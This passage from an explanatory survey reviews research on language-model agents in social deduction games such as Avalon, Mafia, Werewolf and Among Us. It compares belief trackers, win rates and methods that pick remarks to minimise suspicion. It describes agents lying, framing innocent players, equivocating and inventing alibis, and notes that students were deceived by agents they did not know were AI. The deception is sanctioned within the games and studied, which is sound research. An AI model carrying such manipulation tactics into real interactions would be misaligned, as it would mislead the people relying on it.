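| Bob | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Carol | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Dave | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Eve | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The beliefs in the third column are not quite probabilities. They add up to 2.14 rather than 2 because max-product compares only the most likely cases. Summing over all ten pairs would give 0.72 for Alice and 0.60 for Bob, so max-product makes the agent somewhat overconfident about its main suspects in this example.

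### How talk enters, and how beliefs become votes and speech

The last two columns show the effect of chat. GRAIL gives the language model the messages and current beliefs, and has it choose whether suspicion of each player should go up, down or stay the same. It doesn't use a probability from the model because language models often handle numbers badly. The choice sets the player's prior probability of being evil to 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. Raising suspicion therefore multiplies the odds that the player is evil by (0.5 + β)/(0.5 − β), which is 1.86 when β is 0.15 and 3 when β is 0.25. Rahimirad and colleagues keep β close to zero early in the game and raise it as evidence builds up.

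In the example, Carol's chat at β = 0.25 raises her probability of being evil above one half. It also lowers Bob's below one half, because only two players can be evil and Carol is now a stronger candidate for the second evil role. If Bob is evil, he has gained a seat on the next mission by making Carol look bad. The constraint that makes GRAIL good at deduction also allows a successful lie about one player to change the probabilities of others.

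Other trackers handle talk differently. One for Werewolf, covered in a later section, keeps its beliefs as log-odds. *CSP4SDG* (2025) turns each event or remark into a rule about possible deals. In Mafia, a revealed night victim rules out every deal in which that player was mafia. A remark that a player looks like mafia adds a medium weight to the deals in which that player is mafia, and a vote to eliminate them adds a small weight.

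GRAIL's votes follow directly from its beliefs. It always approves the first team, and after that it approves a team only if its belief about every member is below 0.5. When it leads, it proposes the players it trusts most. The language model then writes a short, informal message to defend the choice. Its prompt gives the beliefs as numbers and tells it never to mention them and to sound less certain when they are near 0.5. No step predicts how the listeners will react, so GRAIL has no second-order beliefs.

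### GRAIL's win rates, and ReCon's

Rahimirad and colleagues used one kind of agent for all four good players and another for both evil players, and ran 20 games for each pairing. GRAIL and ReCon ran on GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, played with ordinary prompts. The table shows the good side's win rate.

| Good team | Random evil | ReCon evil | DeepSeek-R1 evil | o4-mini evil | Average |
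|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 (printed as 0.40) |
| ReCon | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| GRAIL | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average without the random team | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | |

GRAIL won the most games as the good team, 60 of 80, but DeepSeek-R1 won 57, which is too close to show that either is better. The comparison with ReCon is more informative because both agents ran on GPT-4.1. ReCon won 34 of 80, and a gap that large must come from the agents' designs rather than luck. GRAIL's design includes its voting rule as well as its beliefs, so the gap may not be due to the beliefs alone.

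ReCon was the hardest evil team to beat, and each of the four non-random good teams had its lowest win rate against it. Together they won 25% of their games against ReCon, compared with 54% against DeepSeek-R1 and 64% against o4-mini. As a good team, ReCon ranked only third of the four.

The evil teams differed in model as well as in method, and none was made up of plain GPT-4.1 agents, so the results can't show whether thinking about how a remark will sound helps liars more than it helps detectors. GPT-4.1 may have been better at playing evil than the other two models. The instructions may also have affected the results. Rahimirad and colleagues told the reasoning agents to sabotage missions by default when they were evil, which gives a tracker evidence against them. If the ReCon players sabotaged less often, they would have been harder to catch whatever they said.

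A vote on a proposed team is also a prediction of whether the team contains an evil player, so scoring votes measures deception detection more directly than the win rate does. GRAIL also had the highest F1 score on these votes, especially after the third mission. ReCon and o4-mini got worse in the fifth round, when they had the longest history to track.

Rahimirad and colleagues also replaced ReCon players with GRAIL players one at a time:

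| Good team | Win rate against ReCon | Win rate against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ReCon | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 GRAIL, 3 ReCon | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 GRAIL, 2 ReCon | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 3 GRAIL, 1 ReCon | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 4 GRAIL | 0.45 | 0.90 |

A single GRAIL agent made almost no difference to the win rate, and the voting rules probably explain much of this. A team needs four approvals out of six, so two evil players and two gullible good ones can outvote two GRAIL agents, while three GRAIL agents can block any team. This fits the results against ReCon, where the win rate rose only with the third GRAIL agent. Against o4-mini, it already rose a lot with the second, so that agent's proposals or arguments must have mattered too.

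### What the language model contributes

To separate the tracker's contribution from the language model's, Rahimirad and colleagues ran GRAIL on the 2024 Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, playing 40 games with each version. Without the language prior, GRAIL still won 75% of its games on the smallest model. When its beliefs came only from the language model's judgements, its win rate fell sharply as the model got smaller. The full version did better than either.

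The smaller models interpreted the chat poorly. When "increase" answers were treated as accusations, their F1 score was 0.47 for the smallest model, 0.60 for the middle one and 0.73 for the largest. With the smallest model, belief accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.76 as β, the weight given to the chat, rose from 0.05 to 0.25. With the largest, it stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, so giving the chat more weight barely improved accuracy. The main benefit of the language prior was that, in games between agents, beliefs became confident and accurate by the third round rather than the fourth or fifth.

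The performance of reasoning agents depended much more on model size than GRAIL's did. GRAIL on the smallest Llama model won more often than an agent using a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When Llama models played without a tracker, the largest did worse than the mid-sized one because its good players gave in when evil players asked to join the team. GRAIL's voting rule prevents this as long as the chat has not already changed the agent's beliefs.

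GRAIL also produced less output, about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per game compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents. The amount of input was about the same. With the largest models, an average turn took 20 seconds for GRAIL and 85 seconds for DeepSeek-R1.

Agents with accurate beliefs could still make false statements. Using GPT-4.1 as a judge, Rahimirad and colleagues found false statements about the game in 9% of GRAIL's messages when it used the largest Llama model and 25% when it used the smallest. The rate for the full DeepSeek-R1 was 20%.

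Role inference can also be improved without a separate tracker. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training language models from several families made them better at identifying hidden roles from records of Avalon and Werewolf games. But training on the outcomes of full Avalon games was unstable.

### Playing against people

Rahimirad and colleagues then tested GRAIL on 44 college students in 15 sessions. In a normal session, two students played evil and a third played good alongside three AI agents. Each group played two games, one with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, and the order varied between sessions. The students didn't know that any players were AI. The researchers ran two groups at once so that six people were in the room, and delayed the agents' messages to imitate typing. Some students still noticed that they were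 not talking to people.

The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%), a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The evidence is stronger that GRAIL was better at detection. Its votes separated clean teams from compromised ones more accurately than the votes of the human good players (p = 0.007) or o4-mini (p = 0.010).

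The students also rated how helpful the good players' comments were, on a scale of 1 to 5. Students playing evil gave GRAIL an average of 3.88, compared with 3.57 for human good players and 2.95 for o4-mini. The gap between the two agents was smaller among students playing good, who gave GRAIL 3.69 and o4-mini 3.40. But Rahimirad and colleagues say that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively and that several copies of it on one team repeat each other.

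GRAIL's beliefs still moved in the right direction against people, but they stayed less certain than against other agents. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than language-model agents, though the agents were from 2025. Some of the difference may come from people's moves rather than their lies, because the reasoning agents had instructions to sabotage by default. The language prior also changed GRAIL's beliefs more in the games against people, so human players' actions may have revealed less about their roles than what they said.

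### Trackers and concealment

GRAIL plays only on the good side, in a version of Avalon without Merlin, so its team has no secret to protect. Rahimirad and colleagues chose this version to study detecting deception rather than producing it. Their results therefore measure how much tracking roles helps the good majority. They do not show whether it would help the evil players, or how the balance between the sides would change if both used it.

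GRAIL would need changes to play Merlin. Merlin assigns each player a probability of either 0 or 1 of being evil, so under GRAIL's rule, from the second mission on, he would reject every team that included an evil player, and the Assassin could identify him by his votes. Rahimirad and colleagues say that playing Merlin or an evil role would require second-order beliefs, which they leave to future work.

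Explicit probabilities can still help a player hide its role. In *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, West and Fendt (2025) used a program called Avalocution to let DeepRole talk. The program starts from the probabilities that an outside observer would assign, removes the role assignments in which the speaker is evil, and rescales the rest. It does this for every bot, including Merlin and the evil players, so each talks as an ordinary good player in that seat would. Avalocution builds remarks from about 100 templates and matches them to these beliefs. A bot can say "I know you're a spy" only if such a player would be at least 90% sure.

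An evil bot thus gets a consistent cover story from the same numbers that a detector would use. The story does not change depending on who suspects the bot, so this deception is much simpler than reasoning about each listener's beliefs. Merlin gets the same cover, but his remarks then convey none of his secret knowledge.

### Revac and the MindGames competition

Revac also keeps a record of the other players outside the conversation, but leaves the estimates to the language model. It competed in the social deduction track of the MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and won the division for models of any size. The track had a separate division for small open models. Its game was six-player Mafia with two mafiosi, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), 76 teams entered 944 agents across the competition's four games.

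*Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that first uses a reviewer prompt to analyse the game and estimate everyone's role, then an action prompt to turn the analysis into a remark or vote. A later version added two kinds of memory. Player profiles summarise each player's claims, votes and consistency. The Social Alignment Graph has an arrow for each accusation, defence or vote, with a negative weight for attacks and a positive one for support. The final version, Revac_8, also chooses a tone, such as aggressive or withdrawn.

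The graph adds information about relationships between players, which GRAIL's role variables do not represent. In one match, Player 0 claimed to be the detective and accused Player 3, who also claimed to be the detective. Players 4 and 5 then both claimed to be the doctor, and Player 4 claimed to have protected Player 3. Revac_8 noticed that Player 4's claim conveniently supported Player 3, and correctly concluded that Players 3 and 4 were the two mafiosi. Two players who keep defending each other may be a hidden team, and a sudden wave of accusations against one player may be the mafia's doing.

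Arya and colleagues also tested each version on a separate benchmark of 13 difficult game situations. The table shows the share of roles each version identified correctly.

| Version | GPT-5, low setting | GPT-5-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and action prompts | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| With profiles and graph | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| With tone selection as well (Revac_8) | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

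The profiles and graph raised accuracy for all three models. But GPT-5-mini did not improve on a combined score that also counted a language model's rating of its reasoning. Its largest gain in accuracy came with tone selection, which happens after the reviewer has guessed the roles and so should not affect those guesses. This suggests that chance or some other change to the prompts can shift the results by 15 points. If so, the smaller gains from the memory are also unreliable.

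Arya and colleagues did not measure these effects by role. Their test is about identifying players' roles, which matters mostly to villagers, since the mafia already know their own side. They give an example of a mafia player who escaped attention by sounding confused, but they don't report how often such deception works.

The competition result is inconclusive. Revac_8 won 82.7% of its 52 games, only slightly more than the runner-up, which won 82.0% of its 50. Half of the Mafia games in the final stage contained at least one invalid action, and *MINDGAMES* concludes that the rankings mostly reflected which agents survived other agents' errors.

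One team found that adding role guesses and summaries to the memory of an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lowered its win rate from 25.0% to 16.7%. The win rate rose to 45.0% only after the team trained the model on games played by a stronger one. GRAIL's tracker worked with a model of similar size without such training, probably because the tracker did the inference for the language model.

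Two other entries did report results by side. One used one GPT-5-mini agent to estimate roles and another to choose actions. It won 75.0% of games as a villager and 62.5% as mafia, compared with 8.3% and 25.0% for a single agent with minimal prompts. These percentages appear to come from only 12 village games and 8 mafia games per version, so only the village gain is clearly more than luck. The other entry gave GPT-5-nano a structured summary of the game, explicit beliefs and goals, and lessons from past games. Its village win rate rose from 16% to 60%, while its mafia win rate stayed between 88% and 96%.

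In both cases the villagers gained more than the mafia, even when the gains are measured in odds to account for the mafia's high starting win rate. But each entry's final win rates as villagers and as mafia add up to more than 100%, so it must have played against other agents. The gains therefore don't show how the balance between the two sides would shift if both were upgraded.

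## Choosing words by predicting how others will take them

Unlike GRAIL, ReCon predicts how others will react to a remark, but it does this for only one draft and describes the reactions only in words. Two agents for the variant One Night Ultimate Werewolf choose their remarks more systematically. One learned from past games which kind of remark tends to win, and the other compares hundreds of possible remarks by how much suspicion each would leave on the speaker.

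### Why listeners' beliefs matter in One Night Ultimate Werewolf

The game has one night, one discussion and one vote. The village wins if the vote kills a werewolf. During the night, the Robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new one, and the Troublemaker may swap two other players' cards without looking. The Seer can look at another player's card, and the Insomniac checks their own at the end of the night. A player's final card decides their team, so someone who drew a werewolf card may be on the village team by morning without knowing it.

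*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a three-player version with two werewolves and a Robber. The werewolves know who the Robber is, but not whether he has taken one of their cards. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If nobody is allowed to speak, the Robber can take a card at random and always win.

If he may speak, his words can change what the werewolves believe. Let α be the probability they then give to his not having swapped. For values of α between 1/4 and 1/2, and under some further conditions, Jin and colleagues found an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The Robber's expected payoff in it is

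1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²).

This equals 1 when α is 1/2, 0.25 when α is 1/3 and −1 when α is 1/4. It doesn't depend on what he did that night, so his best speech leaves the werewolves thinking it equally likely that he did or didn't swap. However, the result takes their beliefs as given and doesn't show that he can produce them. He also gets 1 when nobody speaks, so in this small game talking can't help him and may hurt him.

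### Learning which tactic to use

Jin and colleagues then built an agent that chooses a tactic before it speaks. A language model guesses everyone's role, a small trained policy picks one of six tactics, and the language model writes a remark to match. The six tactics are honest and deceptive versions of offering evidence, accusing someone and defending someone. "Deceptive" here means contrary to what the speaker knows or believes, so a deceptive accusation names a player the agent doesn't suspect.

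The policy learned from records of games GPT-4 played, because generating new games during training would have been too slow. It estimates how well each tactic will work in the current situation, and its only reward is the result of the game. It never predicts what listeners think, and their reactions affect it only through which remarks led to wins.

Jin and colleagues tested the agent in one seat of a five-player game. The agent ran on Gemini Pro, and the other four players guessed roles but did not choose tactics.

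| Agent in the tested seat | Win rate among Gemini Pro players | Win rate among GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Role guesses only | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Role guesses and a random tactic | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Role guesses and a tactic the language model chose | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Role guesses and a learned tactic | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With 30 games per entry, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 13 points. The learned policy's 30-point gain among Gemini players is probably real, but its lead over letting the language model choose the tactic could be luck. Choosing tactics at random did not help, so the benefit comes from choosing a suitable one.

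Both sides did better when whole teams used the learned policy, and the village improved more than the werewolves. Jin and colleagues suggest that werewolves already win so often that they have less room to improve.

### How MultiMind chooses a remark

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind*, gave an agent for the same game an explicit model of its listeners. On each turn it goes through five steps:

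1. **Simplify the discussion.** A language model turns each remark into one or more triples of speaker, act and target. There are seven acts: supporting a player, suspecting a player, and saying that a player has one of the five roles.
2. **Add face and tone.** When people are playing, separate models label their facial expressions from video and their tone of voice from audio. Both use the same eight labels, such as happy, angry and neutral. Agents simply choose labels for themselves.
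3. **Predict suspicion.** A small neural network reads the triples and labels so far and fills in a table, B. The entry B[j, i] is the probability that player j gives to player i being the werewolf, and each player's row adds up to 1.
4. **Search for a plan.** The agent looks for the triples and labels that would minimise the other players' total suspicion of it, Σ B[j, i] over every player j other than the agent i.
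5. **Write the remark.** A language model puts the chosen triples into a natural sentence.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 games between agents. After every remark they asked each agent whom it suspected, and the network learned to predict the answers. For games against people, they trained it further on 184 recorded human games. Where the recordings had no notes on what players were thinking, they used GPT-4o to guess whom the players suspected.

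A plan consists of a face label, a tone label and up to three triples, which allows about 2.8 million combinations. MultiMind tries 500 of them using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds plans one choice at a time and returns more often to choices that have worked well. At each point it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q/N + 1.414 × √(ln M / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried the branch, Q is the branch's total reward so far, and M is the number of visits to the point from which it branches. The reward is the total suspicion with a minus sign. The first term favours successful branches and the second favours neglected ones. At the end, the agent uses the best complete plan it has found.

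### The same turn as a werewolf and as a villager

Suppose Bob has just said that he suspects Dave, and it is Dave's turn to speak. The table gives invented predictions of how strongly each listener would suspect Dave after each of three remarks he could make.

| Dave's remark | Alice | Bob | Carol | Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Alice | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Accuses Bob of being the werewolf | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
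| Claims to be the Insomniac and suspects Eve | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

If Dave is the werewolf, he chooses the third remark because it has the lowest total, and his claim is a lie that frames an innocent player.

If Dave really is the Insomniac, the network's predictions stay the same because its only input is the public discussion, so he again chooses the third remark. His claim is now true, but he may have no reason to suspect Eve, and might even be convinced that Bob is the werewolf. The total he is minimising doesn't depend on his role or his suspicions. His role can affect only how the language model words the remark.

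This objective suits a werewolf better than a villager. Each listener's suspicions add up to 1, so a listener who suspects Dave less must suspect others more. If Dave is the only werewolf, the added suspicion falls on villagers, which is what he wants. If he is a villager, the change helps his team only when the added suspicion falls on the werewolf.

### Which side gained

Zhang and colleagues found that MultiMind helped the villagers more than the werewolf when whole teams used it, contrary to what one would expect from the above. They ran every agent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and played 30 games per pairing, each with one werewolf against four villagers. The table shows the village's win rate, including results for Jin and colleagues' learned-tactic agent.

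| Village | Plain werewolf | Learned-tactic werewolf | MultiMind werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Learned tactic | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| MultiMind | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

MultiMind's corner cells cover games where neither side, one side or both sides had the module. The village gained 23 points when only it had the module, and the werewolf gained 7 when only it did. When both had it, the village won 30% of games, a net shift of 7 points in its favour. The standard error is about 11 points, so the true shift could be zero or favour the werewolf. The werewolf's use of MultiMind cancelled 17 of the village's 23 points. ReCon similarly lost most of its benefit against itself. The net shift for the learned-tactic agent was 10 points, which is also too small to be sure of.

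Zhang and colleagues attribute the village's larger gain to teammates who reason alike and so coordinate well. But the village also had four copies of the module, while the werewolf had only one. In another 400 games, the researchers filled each seat at random from five types of agent, so villagers no longer shared a method. MultiMind won 70.9% of its games as the werewolf, compared with 58.2% for the plain agent, and 44.4% as a villager, compared with 33.0%. These gains of about 13 and 11 points suggest that one copy helps either role by a similar amount, and that the village gained more earlier because it had more copies.

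The votes against MultiMind measure how well it met its actual objective. As a werewolf, it received an average of 1.05 votes per game, while the other agents received between 1.20 and 1.44. As a villager, it received 0.83, the same as the learned-tactic agent, but it won 44.4% of games and that agent won 37.2%. Drawing less suspicion can't explain why MultiMind won more often than the learned-tactic agent as a villager.

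### What the parts contribute

Zhang and colleagues also changed the listener model and the search. Each version played 50 games in each role against plain agents.

| Predictor and search | Win rate as werewolf | Win rate as village |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 200 plans | 78% | 28% |
| Small network, 200 plans | 76% | 26% |
| Small network, 500 plans | 84% | 48% |
| Small network, 1,000 plans | 84% | 50% |
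| Small network, 500 random plans | 76% | 38% |
| Small network, 500 plans, breadth-first | 80% | 42% |
| Small network, 500 plans, depth-first | 68% | 20% |

The small network guided the search no better than Gemini did, but it was far faster. Searching 200 plans took 4.4 seconds with the network and more than ten minutes with Gemini. The speed matters because with only 200 plans, MultiMind did about as well as a plain agent in either role. Increasing the number to 500 added 22 points for the village and 8 for the werewolf, and increasing it to 1,000 added almost nothing more.

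The evidence for tree search itself is weaker. Across both roles, agents using it won 66% of games, compared with 57% for random plans, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. Depth-first search probably did badly because it used its 500 tries on a few similar plans.

Removing the face and tone labels made the network's predictions less accurate, especially on the human recordings. The agent still won almost as often, averaging 63% without the labels and 65% with them. Those games were between agents that chose their own labels, so the win rates don't measure how much an agent gains from reading a real face.

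Zhang and colleagues tested MultiMind by having eight volunteers each play ten games with four agents. MultiMind won 42% of its games, the learned-tactic agent 41%, the volunteers 40% and the plain agent 26%. A volunteer voted for a given MultiMind agent in 19% of games and for a given plain agent in 32%, compared with 25% for random voting. Each type of agent appeared only about 64 times, so the difference in votes is suggestive at best. The results also combine both roles, so we can't tell whether people trusted MultiMind's honest villagers or fell for its werewolves. One werewolf certainly fooled a human Seer. It supported the Seer, cast suspicion on two other players and accused Player 2, and the Seer then voted for Player 2.

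### What deceptive speech consists of

The words agents use to deceive are the subject of *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, the 2026 study that adapted Among Us into text. Agents built on Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games, 100 in each of 11 set-ups, with one to three impostors among four to eight players. Gemini sorted what they said in meetings into three forms of deception:

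- **Equivocation**, or vague wording that misleads while staying technically true, made up 91.2%. One example is a player who admits having been near Storage but "didn't really see what happened".
- **Falsification**, or stating something the speaker knows to be false, made up 2.2%.
- **Concealment**, or leaving out relevant facts, made up 0.7%.

The remaining 6.0% was missing or impossible to classify. Games with more ejections had more equivocation (a correlation of 0.57), perhaps partly because they had more meetings. None of the three forms predicted who won.

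The 91.2% may be too high. The published categories have no label for a remark that isn't deceptive, and 98% of what the agents said was directives, such as a suggestion to check a certain room. Such a suggestion is neither true nor false, so a classifier could easily label it vague. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 remarks. But if the sample had the same mix of labels as the full set, two coders assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 84% of the time.

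Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, found nearly the reverse in a version of Among Us set in Minecraft. They used a language model to label acts of deception in 192 games, with impostors built on GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B. Of 4,492 verbal deceptions, 92% were falsifications and only 1.4% were equivocations.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that impostors in Minecraft need to hedge less because they can deal with suspicion through their actions. The instructions must also have mattered, because impostors in half of the games were told to invent specific alibis and to frame someone. Different definitions also account for part of the gap. When an impostor suggested closely watching a quiet player who was an innocent crewmate, Ahn and colleagues counted the suggestion as a falsification. The same remark might well have counted as equivocation in the text study.

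A detector that checks statements against the record of the game would miss most deception in either study. In the text version, only about 2% of the deceptive remarks were false statements. In Minecraft, false alibis and invented sightings, the easiest lies to check, made up 24% of verbal deception, while counter-accusations made up 36%. An impostor who says that Jason seems suspicious is lying about its own opinion, which no record of events can disprove. MultiMind's "support" and "suspect" acts also express opinions.

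A detector that checks for falsehoods would also flag honest players, because agents on the good side, such as GRAIL, sometimes make false statements. Scores for spotting individual lies therefore measure only part of what a detector has to do. The detector must also notice when a player avoids a question or keeps directing suspicion at people who turn out to be innocent.

### When deception includes movement

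Ahn and colleagues chose Minecraft so that agents could deceive by moving as well as by talking. Eight agents, two of them impostors, see the world through images and write short programs to walk, do tasks or attack. When impostors relied only on what was in view, they made no kills in ten games, so in the main experiments every agent also received a list of the other players' last known positions.

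The 192 games tested each part of the impostors' design separately, with 96 games per setting.

| Part | Simpler version | Impostors' win rate | More elaborate version | Impostors' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recent events | 49% | Belief tracker | 42% |
| Planning | One step at a time | 41% | Long-term plan | 50% |
| Reflection | None | 41% | Lessons after each meeting | 50% |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. When Ahn and colleagues repeated the tests with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, every difference went in the same direction as before, but planning and reflection each added only 2 points. The evidence about memory is a little stronger. Across all four models, impostors won 95 of 192 games with plain memory and 76 of 192 with the belief tracker, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

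The tracker is an extra call to a language model that updates a suspicion score and notes for every player at each step. Ahn and colleagues intended an impostor's scores to represent who suspects it, a second-order belief. But the tracker's prompt differs between the two roles only in the role's name, and its question is how suspicion of each player should change. An impostor already knows who the impostors are, so the model may have produced scores of little use. Agents with plain memory also kept basic suspicion scores, so the comparison tests the effect of adding the tracker, not belief reasoning as a whole. The tracker only adds text to the agent's prompt, whereas MultiMind uses its predictions directly to choose what to say.

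Ahn and colleagues changed the crewmates' memory and planning together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. With GPT-4.1-mini, impostors won 60% of games against crewmates that had the belief tracker and planned one step at a time, but 25% against crewmates with plain memory and long-term plans. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 44% and 52%.

Impostors' movements predicted winning better than their words did. Across the 192 games, winning had a correlation of 0.43 with the number of times they checked for witnesses before killing, and 0.41 with fleeing afterwards. The correlation was 0.16 for counter-accusations and close to zero for false alibis. The first two correlations partly reflect the rules, since both movements accompany a kill and impostors usually win by killing.

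Some impostors used both movement and talk to deceive the group. In one game, after the group ejected an innocent player at a meeting, the two impostors held off killing for eight steps and pretended to do tasks. After their next kill, one of them began his defence by conceding that he looked suspicious because he had been near two bodies. The group ejected the innocent player who had reported the second body.

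Crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out both impostors. In a separate experiment, Ahn and colleagues trained a small crewmate model, Qwen3.5-9B, on games that crewmates had won. Against impostors using the original model, the trained crew's win rate rose from 25% to 56%, but the share of impostors ejected fell from 44% to 25%. Each version played only 16 games, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a crew can win more often without getting better at catching impostors.

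The same problem affects a comparison of 12 models over 1,152 games. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. This could mean that skill at lying and skill at detecting lies are related, or only that some models are better at getting things done in Minecraft. The two most successful impostors also deceived in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked first, relied heavily on pretending to do tasks, while Kimi K2.5 relied more on false statements in meetings.

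An impostor can also be too careful about how it looks to others. When Ahn and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, its win rate as an impostor fell from 58% to 21% over 24 games. It kept putting off kills until nobody could see them, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks.

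## How listening agents revise beliefs after accusations and claims

MultiMind predicts how a remark will change listeners' suspicions, but the listeners themselves have to decide how much to revise those suspicions. When Carol accuses Dave of being a werewolf, they have to reconsider both Carol and Dave.

### How much an accusation should count

Suppose Eve is a plain villager in a seven-player game with two werewolves. She knows nothing about the other six players, so each has a one-in-three chance of being a werewolf. Carol then says that Dave is a werewolf. To use this as evidence, Eve needs to know how likely Carol was to say it in each possible case. The table gives invented rates. The second column counts how many of the 15 possible pairs of werewolves fit each case.

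| Case | Pairs | Chance that Carol accuses Dave | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Dave is a werewolf | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Neither is | 6 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Only Carol is | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Both are | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to 3.15. Dave is a werewolf in the first and last cases, so his probability rises from 0.33 to 1.25/3.15, or 0.40. Carol's stays at 0.33 because, at these rates, werewolves accuse Dave as often overall as villagers do.

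Now suppose Eve already had a view of Carol. The same rates give very different results:

| Eve's probability that Carol is a werewolf | Dave before the accusation | Dave after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

If Eve distrusts Carol and Carol accuses Dave, Dave looks more innocent to Eve. Werewolves rarely accuse their partners, so if Carol is a werewolf, Dave probably isn't the other one.

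Dave's accusation should change Eve's belief about Carol when Eve knows something about Dave's role. If Eve is the seer and has already learned that Dave is a villager, the accusation raises the probability that Carol is a werewolf from 0.40 to 0.53. If she has learned that Dave is a werewolf, the accusation lowers that probability from 0.20 to 0.04.

Role claims work similarly, but fewer players have a reason to make them. Suppose the real seer claims the role with probability 0.5, each of the two werewolves falsely claims it with probability 0.1, and plain villagers never do. Someone who claims to be the seer is then telling the truth with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. If each werewolf bluffs with probability 0.25, this falls to 50%. A listener therefore needs some idea of how often liars make a claim in order to judge it.

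### Measuring belief shifts in Werewolf

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* tests whether language models revise their beliefs in this way. The researchers had seven open-weight models play 200 seven-player games with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then picked out 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or directly accused them. Its labels matched those of two human readers on 144 of 150 sampled messages.

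For each message, the researchers showed the model what a surviving member of the village team had seen of the game. The model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then saw the message and its own ratings, and reported how far the message shifted its belief about each player, again from −3 to +3. The researchers tested 29 open-weight models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. They ran 11 of these both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

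Before the message, larger models were better at telling werewolves from villagers. The gap between the average ratings of real werewolves and real villagers was 0.80 points for models with up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 points for those with more than 10 billion.

A direct accusation still raised the models' suspicion of its target, by an average of 0.98 points when a villager made it and 0.74 when a werewolf did. Voicing a milder suspicion had about half the effect. The models also became less suspicious of the accuser, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 for werewolves.

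The next table shows how the model's suspicion of the accused player changed when it had already rated the accuser −3 or −2 ("trusted") and when it had already rated the accuser +2 or +3 ("distrusted"). The figures combine mild suspicions and direct accusations.

| Models | Trusted villager | Trusted werewolf | Distrusted villager | Distrusted werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, up to 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
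| Open, 30 billion or more | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| All 40 open configurations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

Open models reacted almost equally to trusted villagers and trusted werewolves, at 0.94 and 0.96. The researchers conclude that once a model trusts an accuser, it tends to accept the accusation without considering that the accuser may be mistaken or lying.

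The equal shifts don't prove this by themselves. If two speakers seem equally trustworthy, a perfect reasoner would also give their accusations equal weight unless something else set them apart. The mistake may have come earlier, when the model decided to trust the werewolf. Still, telling the two apart would have helped a listener a lot, since the published averages imply that about three-quarters of trusted villagers' accusations named a real werewolf, compared with about one in ten of trusted werewolves'. The open models didn't make this distinction, and false accusations by trusted werewolves moved them slightly more than true ones (0.97 against 0.89).

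The small models' response to distrusted accusers is more clearly wrong. When a werewolf they distrusted accused somebody, they became more suspicious of the target and 0.56 points less suspicious of the accuser. Models with at least 30 billion parameters instead became slightly less suspicious of the target, like Eve in the example, and 0.47 points more suspicious of the accuser.

### Closed models and the limits of the test

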